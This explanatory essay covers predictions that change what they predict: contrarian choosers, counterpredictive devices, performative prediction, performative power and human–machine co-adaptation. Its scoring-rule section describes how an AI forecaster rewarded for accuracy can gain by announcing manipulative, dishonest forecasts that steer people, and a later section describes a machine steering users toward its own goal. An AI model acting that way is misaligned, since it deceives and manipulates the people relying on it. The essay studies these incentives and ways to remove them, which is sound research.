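$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,c(0.49)(1 - 0.49) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c(0.51)(0 - 0.51) = 0.255\,\bigl[c(0.49) - c(0.51)\bigr].$$

The error is 0 for any test that gives the two figures the same weight, and small for any test whose weights change gradually. As the forecaster moves the figures closer together, for example to 0.499 and 0.501, the error shrinks towards 0 for every continuous test. But a test that singles out one of the figures still detects the failure.

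Perdomo also randomises the forecast, but for a milder contrarian, whose chance of doing A is always one percentage point away from the announced figure, and proves that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently. Forecasts that are right on average fall short of what Morgenstern thought impossible, because any single announcement can still be wrong. Someone who knows the stricter contrarian's habit would also ignore the stated probability and treat "0.49" as a sure sign that A will happen.

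### Whether the chooser has to believe a correct prediction

A contrarian sets out to prove the forecaster wrong. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who worked on the brain, argued in 1960 that predictions of a choice have a peculiar status even for someone with no such wish. JLS (2011), in *Grice's "Indeterminacy*, a blog post, reproduces much of an article by C. Tinker that sets out the argument. Its steps are as follows:

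1. Whatever a person believes has a counterpart in the state of that person's brain, so a belief cannot change unless the brain changes.
2. A "superscientist" has a complete and correct description of the person's brain just before a choice, and can deduce the choice from it.
3. The brain in the description does not yet contain the belief that the description is true.
4. If the person came to believe the description, the brain would change, and the description would be out of date.
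5. Onlookers would therefore be right to accept the description and mistaken to reject it, but the person would not be right to accept it.

The superscientist might prepare an adjusted description that allows for the effect of the person believing it. This is a kind of fixed point, since the person would be right to believe it. But it is correct only if the person believes it, so someone who rejected it would not be mistaken either. MacKay concluded that no prediction of a choice is owed the chooser's "unconditional assent", which would require that the chooser be correct to believe it and mistaken to disbelieve it. He thought this was enough for freedom, even if the brain is a machine.

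The fourth step is sound for a complete description of the brain, because any new belief makes that description inaccurate in some detail. It is weaker for a prediction of what someone will do. A person who always orders tea can hear "you will order tea", believe it and order tea. The belief changes the person's brain but not what they order, and the prediction would have been just as correct if they had dismissed it and still ordered tea.

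William Hasker also objected that if the superscientist already knows the person will hear the adjusted prediction and believe it, the person is not actually able to disbelieve it. Disbelief may be logically possible, but the outcome doesn't seem to be up to them. MacKay replied that Hasker had confused what a person is psychologically able to reject with what a person is rationally obliged to accept. On this reply, MacKay's claim concerns only what the chooser would be unreasonable to deny, and it is compatible with earlier causes having already fixed the choice. Hasker thought that a free act can have no sufficient prior cause, so he had no reason to call such a choice free.

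Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, object to the standard of truth in MacKay's argument, which requires a true prediction to remain true whether or not the person learns of it and believes it. By that standard, a forecast that a falling glass will break is not true if someone who heard it could have caught the glass, even if the glass does break. Ordinarily, that forecast would count as true. They also deny that freedom requires unpredictability. If a man helps his neighbour mend a shed because he sees no reason to refuse, he is no less free because someone correctly predicted it.

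### An agent who works out the prediction

MacKay's superscientist can keep the prediction secret and be right. Scriven argued that secrecy doesn't always help, because in some cases the person can work out the prediction without being told. In one of his examples, an insurance agent turns down a driver with a terrible record. The agent never says that he expects another accident, but the driver can infer it from the refusal, and may then drive more carefully and prove the prediction wrong.

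The formal argument has a predictor and a chooser, and Scriven makes three assumptions about the chooser:

1. The chooser is rational and able to take any of at least two options.
2. The chooser prefers making the predictor wrong to anything at stake between the options.
3. The chooser knows all the information that the predictor uses, and has the means and the time to work out what it implies before choosing.

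If the predictor's information implies that the chooser will take a certain option, the chooser works this out, knows that the predictor has reached the same result, and takes another option. The information therefore implied something false. Scriven concludes that the predictor's information must either contain an error or imply no prediction. The predictor can guess, and may guess correctly, but has no rational ground for confidence.

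The predictor cannot avoid defeat by reaching a prediction and then reversing it, because the chooser can copy any number of reversals and defy the final prediction. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson accept this point but object that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes both parties finish their calculations. If the predictor has not finished, its failure shows only that that predictor had too little computing power, and a chooser who has not finished doesn't know which prediction to defy.

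The amount of calculation each side needs depends on how much the other side does, because each has to work through the other's reasoning. For example, suppose that the predictor needs at least one hour more than the chooser, and the chooser at least one hour more than the predictor. If $P$ and $C$ are the hours available to each, both can finish only if

$$P \ge C + 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad C \ge P + 1,$$

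which no pair of numbers satisfies. With ten hours against eight, the side with ten wins. Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that both can finish the "Compatibility Premise", and see no reason to accept it. They grant that for any given predictor there could be a chooser whom that predictor cannot predict. Scriven wanted the stronger conclusion that some possible chooser would defeat every possible predictor. A chooser with no limit on calculation might do so, but if the Compatibility Premise is false, that chooser would have to be able to calculate for ever, which Lewis and Richardson don't accept as possible even in principle.

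Their reply means that Scriven's argument against secret predictions applies to few people. To defy an online shop's secret forecast, a shopper would need the shop's data and model, and enough time to run the model before buying. A shopper who is told the forecast doesn't need to calculate anything.

### Devices that defy any announced prediction

In their version, Rummens and Cuypers therefore require the predictor to announce its prediction. At a fixed time, it must print either 0 or 1 to predict which digit a second system will output. The second system reads the printout and later outputs the other digit, so whichever digit the predictor prints is wrong. A faster predictor would also fail, because the second system would still have time to respond to the printout.

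The second system needs no free will, since a simple program can turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Philosophers now call such a system a counterpredictive device. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael asks what would happen if the mathematician Laplace's imaginary intelligence, which knows the position and momentum of every particle in the universe, had to reveal its prediction to such a device.

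The example is compatible with determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Both machines can be fully deterministic. Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it fails to find a solution. It will then print 0, and the device will output 1. An observer outside the universe, whose prediction affects nothing in it, could foresee both events.

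Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. The initial state of the universe and its laws fix both $P$ and $A$. The outside observer adds its own prediction, $P^*$, and can set it equal to $A$. The predictor inside the universe has no additional quantity to adjust, so its prediction is correct only if $P$ happens to equal $A$, which nothing guarantees.

The predictor inside the device can calculate that it is about to print 0 and that the device will then answer 1, but if it printed 1 instead, the device would answer 0. Suppose it prints 0 and also writes "1" on a slip of paper sealed where the device cannot read it. The printed prediction is false and the sealed one is true, although the same machine made both from the same information. The predictor therefore cannot tell the device the truth about its answer, even though the device is deterministic and can be predicted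 in secret.

Scholars still disagree about what the puzzle means for free will. In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2024) rejects the view that the puzzle reveals a kind of freedom within a deterministic world, and argues that it has no implications for determinism or the predictability of deterministic systems. Rummens and Cuypers agree that a machine's unpredictability is no evidence of freedom, but think the ability to respond to a revealed prediction may be part of freedom.

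People seldom behave like the device that defies every prediction it is told. Rummens and Cuypers contrast that device with a "fatalist" mechanism that does whatever the announcement states. Most people presumably fall between the two and go along with a prediction unless they learn something that gives them a reason to defy it. For example, a man might accept a forecast that he will buy a coat until he discovers that the shop made the forecast to manipulate him, and then leave without the coat. Had the shop hidden both the forecast and its purpose, he might have bought it.

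## Telling accurate prediction from influence

Most software that models its users does not show them its predictions. It acts on a prediction, records what the person does, and later retrains the model on those records. If the predictions prove right, people may have been going to act that way anyway, or the use of the model may have led them to do so. When the records cannot distinguish these two cases, the person's own behavior cannot be statistically separated from the system's influence.

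### Models that change their own data

Machine learning normally assumes that data come from a fixed source, which a model can predict well or badly but cannot alter. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, replaced the fixed source with a distribution map. Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable numbers that define a model. The distribution map takes $\theta$ to $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of data that people produce while that model is in use. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss, or penalty, for the model's error on a data point $z$, then the model's average loss on the data it brings about is its performative risk:

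$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Changing $\theta$ changes both the predictions and the people, so there are two ways for a model to be the best:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{PR}(\theta).$$

A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has a lower error than any rival when each is measured on the data its own use would produce. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can confirm stability with data from a single model. Confirming optimality requires knowing how people would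 behave under every possible rival.

### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, which here becomes an exercise app. The app predicts whether each user will exercise tomorrow. Half the users belong to a gym ($x = +1$) and half do not ($x = -1$). The app's prediction is $0.5 + tx$, where $t$ is the only number it learns, and the true chance is

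$$0.5 + (0.1 + 0.3t)\,x.$$

If the app predicts 50% for everyone ($t = 0$), 60% of gym members exercise and 40% of the others do. The term $0.3t$ is the app's influence, which pulls people part of the way towards what it predicts.

Each retraining replaces $t$ with $0.1 + 0.3t$, the value that fits the latest data. Starting from 0, $t$ becomes 0.1, 0.13, 0.139 and so on, and settles at $0.1/0.7$, or about 0.143. At that value the model is stable, and it predicts that 64.3% of gym members will exercise, which matches the share who do.

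The stable model does not have the lowest error. The average squared error of a model on its own data works out as

$$0.25 - 0.2t + 0.4t^2,$$

which is smallest at $t = 0.25$.

| Value of $t$ | Prediction for gym members | Share who exercise | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| 0.143 (stable) | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| 0.25 (optimal) | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

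The optimal model overstates the chance for gym members by 7.5 points and understates it for the others by the same amount, which adds about 0.006 to its error. But it also pushes both groups further from 50%, where behaviour is hardest to predict, and this reduces its error by about 0.010. Its error is lower overall because using it has made people more predictable.

Suppose a researcher receives the stable model's records without knowing how the app works. In another town, where an app has no influence, 64.3% of gym members and 35.7% of other users exercise. The best model there makes the same predictions and produces the same records. No statistical analysis of the records could show the researcher which town they came from, however many users they cover.

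Records from earlier rounds of retraining would help a little, because they would show the share of gym members who exercise rising from 60% to 63% and then to 63.9%. But the weather may have improved over the same weeks. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish changes in data caused by a model from changes with outside causes, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients. Both kinds can look like the same drift.

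### Where retraining leads

Retraining settled down in the exercise app because people moved only 0.3 points for each point that the prediction moved. Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition, which depends on three quantities:

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
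- The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least curvature that the loss has as a function of the model. When it is large, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model.
- The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the data or the model.

If two models differ by a distance $d$, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$. This tilts the slope of the loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$, and since the loss curves by at least $\gamma$, its lowest point moves by at most $\varepsilon\beta d/\gamma$. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If

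$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

this factor is below 1, and repeated retraining converges on a single stable model from any starting point.

Without this condition, retraining can go on forever. For example, the abrupt contrarian does an act only if told that it is less likely than not. If the model predicts 1, the outcome is 0. If it is then retrained to predict 0, the outcome is 1. No stable model exists for this person, although a forecast of 0.5 has the lowest performative risk.

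Sometimes the stable model is also optimal. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, describe an app that predicts journey times. A long forecast sends drivers to other routes, which shortens the journey. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather and rain adds 12, but each minute of forecast above 30 takes 0.2 minutes off the actual time. A forecast of 42 minutes on a rainy day then produces a journey of 39.6. Retraining gives forecasts of 39.6 and 40.08, and soon settles at 40, which matches the actual time. Because journey times in this example have no random variation, the stable model makes no errors, and steering drivers could not make it more accurate.

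At the other extreme, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem where the stable model is the worst possible. In a simple version, $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1, every data point is $z = 0.75\,\theta$, and the loss is $-\theta z + \theta^2/2$. Retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75 each time, so it converges to 0. But the performative risk is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at 0. If a developer starts at $\theta = 1$, the risk rises from −0.25 to −0.14 and then −0.08 over the first two rounds, and eventually approaches 0, even though each new model fits the latest data better than the one it replaces.

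Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, whose ideas are approved of there but may not deserve approval elsewhere. Their example uses an artificial loss function. Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable and optimal models are close when influence is weak and the loss changes slowly with the data, but the example shows that this guarantee can be too loose to be useful, even where retraining converges.

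### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

A model can be well calibrated without understanding people. A forecast can influence people and still be correct, and the algorithm behind Perdomo's randomised forecasts achieves calibration however people respond, as long as outcomes lie within a fixed range.

The algorithm makes a forecast for one person at a time, then learns the outcome. For each new person, it adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar people and similar forecasts. If by this measure its forecasts have been too low even at 100%, it forecasts 100%, and if they have been too high even at 0%, it forecasts 0%. Otherwise it searches for a forecast at which the weighted errors cancel out. After $n$ people, the finished predictor picks one of the $n$ forecasting rules at random for each new case. Its calibration error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$,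 so a hundred times as much data cuts the error to about a tenth.

Unlike the convergence condition for retraining, this result allows people's responses to jump when the forecast changes slightly. Such jumps are common in practice. For example, school counsellors may give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, so a tiny change in the forecast can decide whether a pupil gets help. However, Perdomo assumes that forecasts affect only outcomes, not the facts used to make later forecasts. A closed loop often breaks this assumption, as when an app gets someone to exercise and so changes the exercise history used for its next forecast.

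Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can be useless. Suppose everyone is like the milder contrarian, so that the chance of an act is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. Forecasts that alternate at random between 50% and a figure just above it pass the gradual tests of calibration, but they hardly vary, and about half the people do the act. The squared error is about 0.25, the same as from knowing nothing and always forecasting 50%, so the forecasts explain none of the variation in behaviour. If the forecaster had always announced 0%, only 1% of people would have done the act, and the squared error would have been 0.01.

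Perdomo notes that someone who saw only the outcomes and the calibrated forecasts could think the predictor was very good and had no influence on the data. In this example, it has almost total influence and no information about who will do what. A company that defends its user model by citing its calibration has therefore not shown that the model has no influence on people, or even that it can distinguish between them.

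### Why rewarding accuracy can reward manipulation

The usual way to reward honest forecasts is with a proper scoring rule, a formula that scores a forecast against the outcome and gives forecasters the highest expected score when they report the probability they believe. One example is the quadratic score, which is equivalent to squared error for this purpose. These rules assume that the forecast does not affect the event, so they may not avoid the problem. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

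Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once the forecast is published, which makes it a fixed point. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they found cases where some other forecast scores higher than the only honest one. They also showed that if people's response varies smoothly with the forecast and is drawn at random from a broad enough range, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

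Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with two outcomes and the quadratic score, a forecast's error is at most the sensitivity times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the exercise app example, a forecaster rewarded by this score would announce 75% for gym members, knowing that 67.5% will exercise. The sensitivity is 0.3, so the limit is $0.3 \times 25 = 7.5$ points, which equals the forecaster's error.

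For yes-or-no questions, other scoring rules can make the error arbitrarily small if people's sensitivity to the prediction is limited. But those rules are impractical because the stakes must be exponentially larger at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might earn millions for accuracy near two thirds and pennies for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given sensitivity.

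Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of five outcomes under randomly generated linear responses to see how large the errors might be. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecasts missed the resulting probabilities by an average distance of 0.10, about the same error as overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. Because the responses were not based on measurements of how people react, the average indicates only that the errors need not be tiny.

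Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had found the same incentive in a simpler model of yes-or-no forecasts, and proposed scoring rules that remove it in a version of the model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest changing the training procedure so that each new forecast is rewarded for matching the outcomes that followed the previous one. The forecaster then gains nothing by steering people, and under suitable conditions, repeating the procedure leads to an honest forecast. In the exercise app, this is ordinary retraining, which ignores the model's influence and ends at the honest forecast of 64.3%. A developer who takes that influence into account to reduce error gets the manipulative forecast instead.

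Honest forecasts can have very different effects. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers' reactions would make a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% accurate, whichever was published. The quadratic score is 0.82 for both 10% and 90%, so it gives no reason to prefer 10%, the forecast under which the bank would probably survive. Under repeated retraining, the result would depend on the initial forecast.

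### Withholding and randomising predictions

The developer could not measure the exercise app's influence from its records because every user had the same model. Withholding the predictions from a random half of the users makes the influence measurable. If withholding a prediction has the same effect as showing a prediction of 50%, then 60% of gym members exercise without the app's predictions and 64.3% exercise with them. The influence is the 4.3-point difference in exercise divided by the 14.3-point change in the prediction, from 50% to 64.3%, which gives 0.3. Chance differences between the groups make this estimate imprecise, and the developer would need about 2,000 gym members in each half to reliably detect a gap of this size.

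To withhold a prediction, the developer has to hide the displayed figure and turn off everything else the app does because of the prediction, including reminders and suggested workouts. Alternatively, the developer can give everyone predictions and vary them slightly at random, as Waggoner proposes for muscle-controlled cursors. The developer can then estimate how strongly people respond to small changes in the model, but may not learn how they would behave without it.

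The same idea can remove the incentive to manipulate. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier proposals in which an AI system that only answers questions predicts what would happen in a world its answer cannot affect. For example, a developer could seal a random tenth of the forecasts until after the event and reward accuracy on those alone. If nobody reads or acts on a sealed forecast, the system cannot improve its score by wording the forecast to change what happens.

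Randomising individuals gives misleading results when they affect one another. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation system that sends drivers leaving a concert down the same small road, which then jams. If the developer withheld predictions from a random half of the drivers, that half would sit in the same jam, so comparing the two halves would understate the system's influence. The developer would have to switch predictions on and off for whole evenings or whole cities instead.

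A loop with one person raises a similar difficulty over time. In the standard framework, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, people respond to each model as though it were the first they had encountered. But a user who has exercised on an app's advice for six months may keep the habit on days when it gives none. A researcher who used those days as the baseline would see little difference and conclude that the app had no effect. Extensions of the framework allow people's past to affect their responses, but the experimenter would then have to withhold predictions until the earlier influence fades, or begin the experiment before the person first uses the system.

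Withholding a prediction is sometimes hard to justify. Fybish and Susnjak describe a model that predicts whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk may lead doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient then dies as predicted. If doctors do this for every patient above a certain score, the records contain no similar patients who kept the treatment, so there is no way to tell from them how many would have lived with it. Hiding the score from doctors for randomly chosen patients would provide that comparison, but it might deprive some of those patients of a useful warning.

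### Measuring how far a system can move people

An experiment that compares two versions of a model measures the effect of that one change. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a firm could move people if it chose to:

$$P = \max_{a}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,d\bigl(z_i^{a},\, z_i\bigr).$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, $a$ is any action open to the firm, $z_i$ is person $i$'s current data, $z_i^{a}$ is what those data would be if the firm took action $a$, and $d$ is the distance between the two. Performative power is the largest average change across all $n$ people that any single action could cause. Suppose the exercise app uses the stable model and could choose any $t$ from 0 to 0.5, and let $z_i$ be user $i$'s chance of exercising. Moving to $t = 0.5$ causes the largest change, shifting everyone's chance by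 $0.3 \times 0.357$, so the app's performative power is about 11 percentage points.

Hardt and colleagues use the measure to separate learning from steering. A model's error once in use equals its error on the old data plus the change in error as people respond to it. In the exercise app, the model with $t = 0.25$ has an error of 0.241 on the stable model's records, compared with 0.230 for the stable model itself. Once the $t = 0.25$ model is in use, its error falls to 0.225. A firm that only fits past records would never choose this model, but a firm that tries several models on live users and keeps whichever predicts best would, even if nobody there intended to influence anyone.

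Low performative power, $P$, limits what a firm can gain by steering people. If the loss changes by at most $L_z$ for each unit of change in the data, a model fitted to past records has a performative risk at most $4L_zP$ above the optimum. When $P$ is close to zero, accuracy has to come almost entirely from learning. A high $P$ means that the firm could steer people, whether or not it does.

Hardt and colleagues study a theoretical model in which people alter their own data to get a favourable decision. They find that a firm has the most power when it has no competitors and can tailor its decisions to each person. Competition reduces this power, and when two firms offer perfect substitutes, each firm's power can fall to zero. The result assumes that people switch freely to the better offer. An assistant that has stored years of a user's history may be hard to leave, which would weaken the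 protection that competition provides.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate performative power without the firm's cooperation. Suppose a website ranks two items almost equally and puts one of them first. Comparing clicks on items that narrowly ranked first with clicks on items that narrowly missed shows how many clicks the top position itself adds. The firm could swap the top two items for everyone, so the effect of that swap is a lower limit on its power, provided that what one viewer sees does not affect another. Researchers had already measured such position effects for search advertisements. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, add that the measure can also be used to estimate the effect of something a firm has already done.

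Because performative power is an average, it can be small even when a few people are strongly affected. An action that moves one user in a thousand by 50 points and leaves the rest unchanged has an average effect of only 0.05 points. Performative power also depends on what one counts as a change, so the same app might have great power over what people watch and little over how they vote.

### Distribution maps that nobody has measured

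The main practical objection to this theory is that its central quantity, the distribution map, is usually unknown. Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge this when they introduce it. They tested retraining on real credit records, but they simulated borrowers' responses to being scored rather than observing them. They assumed that borrowers would shift certain features, such as the number of open credit lines, in proportion to the weight the model gave each one, and they chose the strength of the response. The simulation shows how retraining behaves if borrowers respond in that way, but not whether real borrowers do or whether a real bank meets the condition $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$.

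Kehrenberg and colleagues classify research by how much the developer knows about the map from each model to the data people produce in response to it. A developer who knows the map well enough to simulate it can retrain in the simulation as often as necessary before releasing anything. Other developers can only release a model and collect data from the people who use it. Some methods then use those data to fit a mathematical model of how people respond, but any error in the fit carries over into the choice of predictor. Finding the optimal model is harder still, because the developer has to explore the whole map, and testing each new point exposes people to another model.

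The objection does not affect the negative results, because a single example is enough to show that calibrated forecasts can be uninformative or that accurate records can hide influence, even if nobody knows how common such cases are. The objection does limit what anyone can claim about a particular recommender or chatbot. Measuring how much of its accuracy comes from influence requires an experiment on its users or a natural experiment, such as a near-tie.

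## When the person and the machine both adapt

In the theory of performative prediction, a developer retrains the model, and people respond to each version according to a fixed rule. But someone who deals with the same machine many times can learn how it reacts and act accordingly. Researchers call it co-adaptation when the person and the machine learn at the same time. The outcome then depends on how each responds to the other's changes, and researchers use game theory to predict where the process will settle.

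### Three kinds of equilibrium

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested such predictions with a simple game. The person picks a number $h$ by moving a mouse, the machine picks a number $m$, and the two numbers together determine a cost for each side:

$$c_H = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125}, \qquad c_M = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + h^2 - hm.$$

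The person's cost $c_H$ is lowest, at 0, when $h = 0.1$ and $m = 0.7$. The machine's cost $c_M$ is lowest when $h$ and $m$ are both 0. Neither side controls both numbers, so the result depends on how each responds to the other.

At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own number. For any fixed $m$, the person does best at $h = m/3 - 2/15$, and for any fixed $h$, the machine does best at $m = h$. Both conditions hold only when $h = m = -0.2$.

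At a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side leads by choosing first, knowing how the other will respond. If the machine always copies the person, the person can pick the pair of equal numbers with the lowest cost, which is 0.2 and 0.2. Leading cuts the person's cost from 0.144 to 0.080.

In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule for responding to whatever the other side does. A shop does this when it offers a discount that depends on how much a customer buys. Customers are free to choose how much to buy, but the shop sets the discount so that their best choice is the one the shop prefers. In the game, the machine can lead with the rule $m = 5h/11$. The person's cost is then lowest at $h = 0$, which is also where the machine's cost is lowest.

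| Outcome | $h$ | $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures (each side correctly expects the other's response) | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leading | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In research on automated decisions, the system usually moves first. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, describes a standard model in which a decision-maker such as a lender announces a rule, and applicants then change their data to get a better result. Some only game the rule, for example by opening extra credit accounts, while others actually become better applicants. Most of this research assumes that applicants know the rule, whereas Chasnov and colleagues gave their participants no such information.

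### Steering people who respond optimally

Chasnov and colleagues recruited 20 people online for each of three experiments and asked them to keep a rectangle as small as possible by moving a mouse or a finger on a touchscreen. The rectangle's height represented $c_H$, and participants did not see $m$. The software sometimes swapped left and right between trials so that people could not memorise a good position.

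In the first experiment, the machine adjusted $m$ to reduce its own cost, at one of seven speeds. At speed zero, $m$ stayed at −0.2 and people settled near the Nash equilibrium. At the highest speed, the machine in effect copied the person immediately, and people settled near the Stackelberg equilibrium. People did better with a faster machine because they could move both numbers together. The result at speed zero is weak evidence about co-adaptation, since people only had to find the best reply to a constant.

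In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people responded to it. It played pairs of trials in which its rules differed by a constant, compared how far $h$ and $m$ had moved, and adopted the best rule for a person who responds in that way. People adjusted to the new rule, and the machine estimated again. In theory, this ends in the table's third outcome, where each side has correct expectations about the other. Over ten rounds, the slopes of the response rules moved significantly in that direction, but the change in the actions was not statistically significant. The change favoured the person, and the machine's cost went up even though it had learned to predict people's responses.

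In the third experiment, the machine started from the copying rule and varied the slope $L$ in $m = Lh$. It played two trials with slightly different slopes, compared its costs, and moved $L$ in the direction that reduced them. According to the formulas, lowering $L$ from 1 to 0.8 shifts the person's best position from 0.2 to 0.13 and reduces the machine's cost from 0.020 to 0.009. Further steps lead to $L = 5/11$. Under that rule, the person's cost is 0.112 for moving to 0.2, compared with 0.096 for staying at 0. Under the copying rule, the person's cost for moving to 0.2 is only 0.080.

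After ten rounds, people had moved close to 0, the machine's optimum. Their responses were consistent with the best available reply to each rule the machine played, yet they ended up worse off than under the copying rule. The machine used only their actions and its own objective function, without estimating what they were trying to achieve, so a system can steer someone with hardly any user model.

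The results only partly matched the theory. The machine's final slopes differed from the predicted 5/11. Its final costs did not differ significantly from the minimum, but with only 20 people, this is weak evidence that they equaled it.

In principle, people could have resisted by reasoning about the machine's rule as well as their own position. Someone who deliberately accepted a tall rectangle whenever the machine tried a lower slope might have led it to raise the slope again. Chasnov and colleagues note that the machine could then adapt to this strategy, and that each side could keep adapting to the other indefinitely, but they did not observe this.

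The experiments show that a machine can steer people without knowing their goals in a game of this kind, but not how easily it could do so in ordinary life. Each side controlled one number, a session lasted 10 to 14 minutes, and participants received a fixed $2. The experimenters also set the person's goal and continuously displayed progress towards it. Someone using a news app has no such display and may not be sure what they want from it.

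### Adaptation that helps the user

A similar method can work in the person's favour. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) gave person and machine a shared cost, $\tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}m^2$, that the machine could not observe. The machine learned where the minimum was from the choices people made to reduce their own cost. Suppose its guess for the best $m$ is 0.6 and its guess for $h$ is already correct. In one trial it makes $m$ follow the mouse, so that $m = h + 0.6$. The person, who is trying to shrink a circle on the screen, does best at $h = -0.3$, which brings $m$ down to 0.3. The machine takes 0.3 as its new guess, and later rounds reduce it to 0.15 and 0.075, approaching the optimum of 0.

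Isa and colleagues tested 80 people, ten for each of eight starting guesses. They tested another 20 people in each of three other versions, in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers. The machine's guesses converged on the person's optimum in all four versions. The experimenters had again prescribed the goal. They propose trying the algorithm on exoskeletons, powered frames that support walking, because there is good evidence that people walk in a way that saves energy. The exoskeleton would then not need a breathing mask to measure its wearer's energy use.

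Brain–computer interfaces rely on co-adaptation too. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) describes systems that detect error-related potentials, electrical signals the brain produces when something goes wrong, and use them to correct the machine's response. In 2014 Amy Orsborn, Jose Carmena and colleagues reported that monkeys had learned to move a cursor using recorded brain activity while the decoder also adapted. Adapting the decoder improved early performance and compensated for changes in the recordings, but the monkeys still became more skilled and retained what they had learned.

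The user of such an interface usually has a specific goal, such as reaching a target on the screen, and the designer rewards the decoder for helping. This makes it fairly easy to tell whether the adaptation has been good for the user. Judging this is harder for systems that people use for many purposes over months or years, and few researchers have studied those. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and found mutual adaptation in only seven. Only 11 of the 50 followed people beyond a single episode.

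### Preferences that move with exposure

In these games, the person's goal stays the same. A recommender may change the goal itself, because what people like can depend on what they have already seen. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, give a simple model of this. Let $\mu_t$ be a viewer's interest in one category of video after the system has shown it $t$ times. Each showing changes the interest to

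$$\mu_{t+1} = (1 + k)\,\mu_t + b.$$

The number $k$ determines whether interest reinforces itself, and the constant $b$ raises or lowers it. Suppose two viewers start with interests of 0.6 and 0.4 in true-crime videos.

| $k$ and $b$ | Start | 1 showing | 2 showings | 3 showings | 10 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 0.2$, $b = -0.1$ | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.12 |
| $k = 0.2$, $b = -0.1$ | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
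| $k = -0.2$, $b = 0.1$ | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| $k = -0.2$, $b = 0.1$ | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

When $k$ is positive, a viewer who starts above 0.5 becomes more and more interested in the videos, and one who starts below 0.5 comes to dislike them. When $k$ is between −2 and 0, interest settles at $-b/k$, here 0.5, no matter how often the system shows the category. When $k$ is below −2, interest swings more and more widely. Whether a taste becomes extreme therefore depends on the viewer as well as the recommender.

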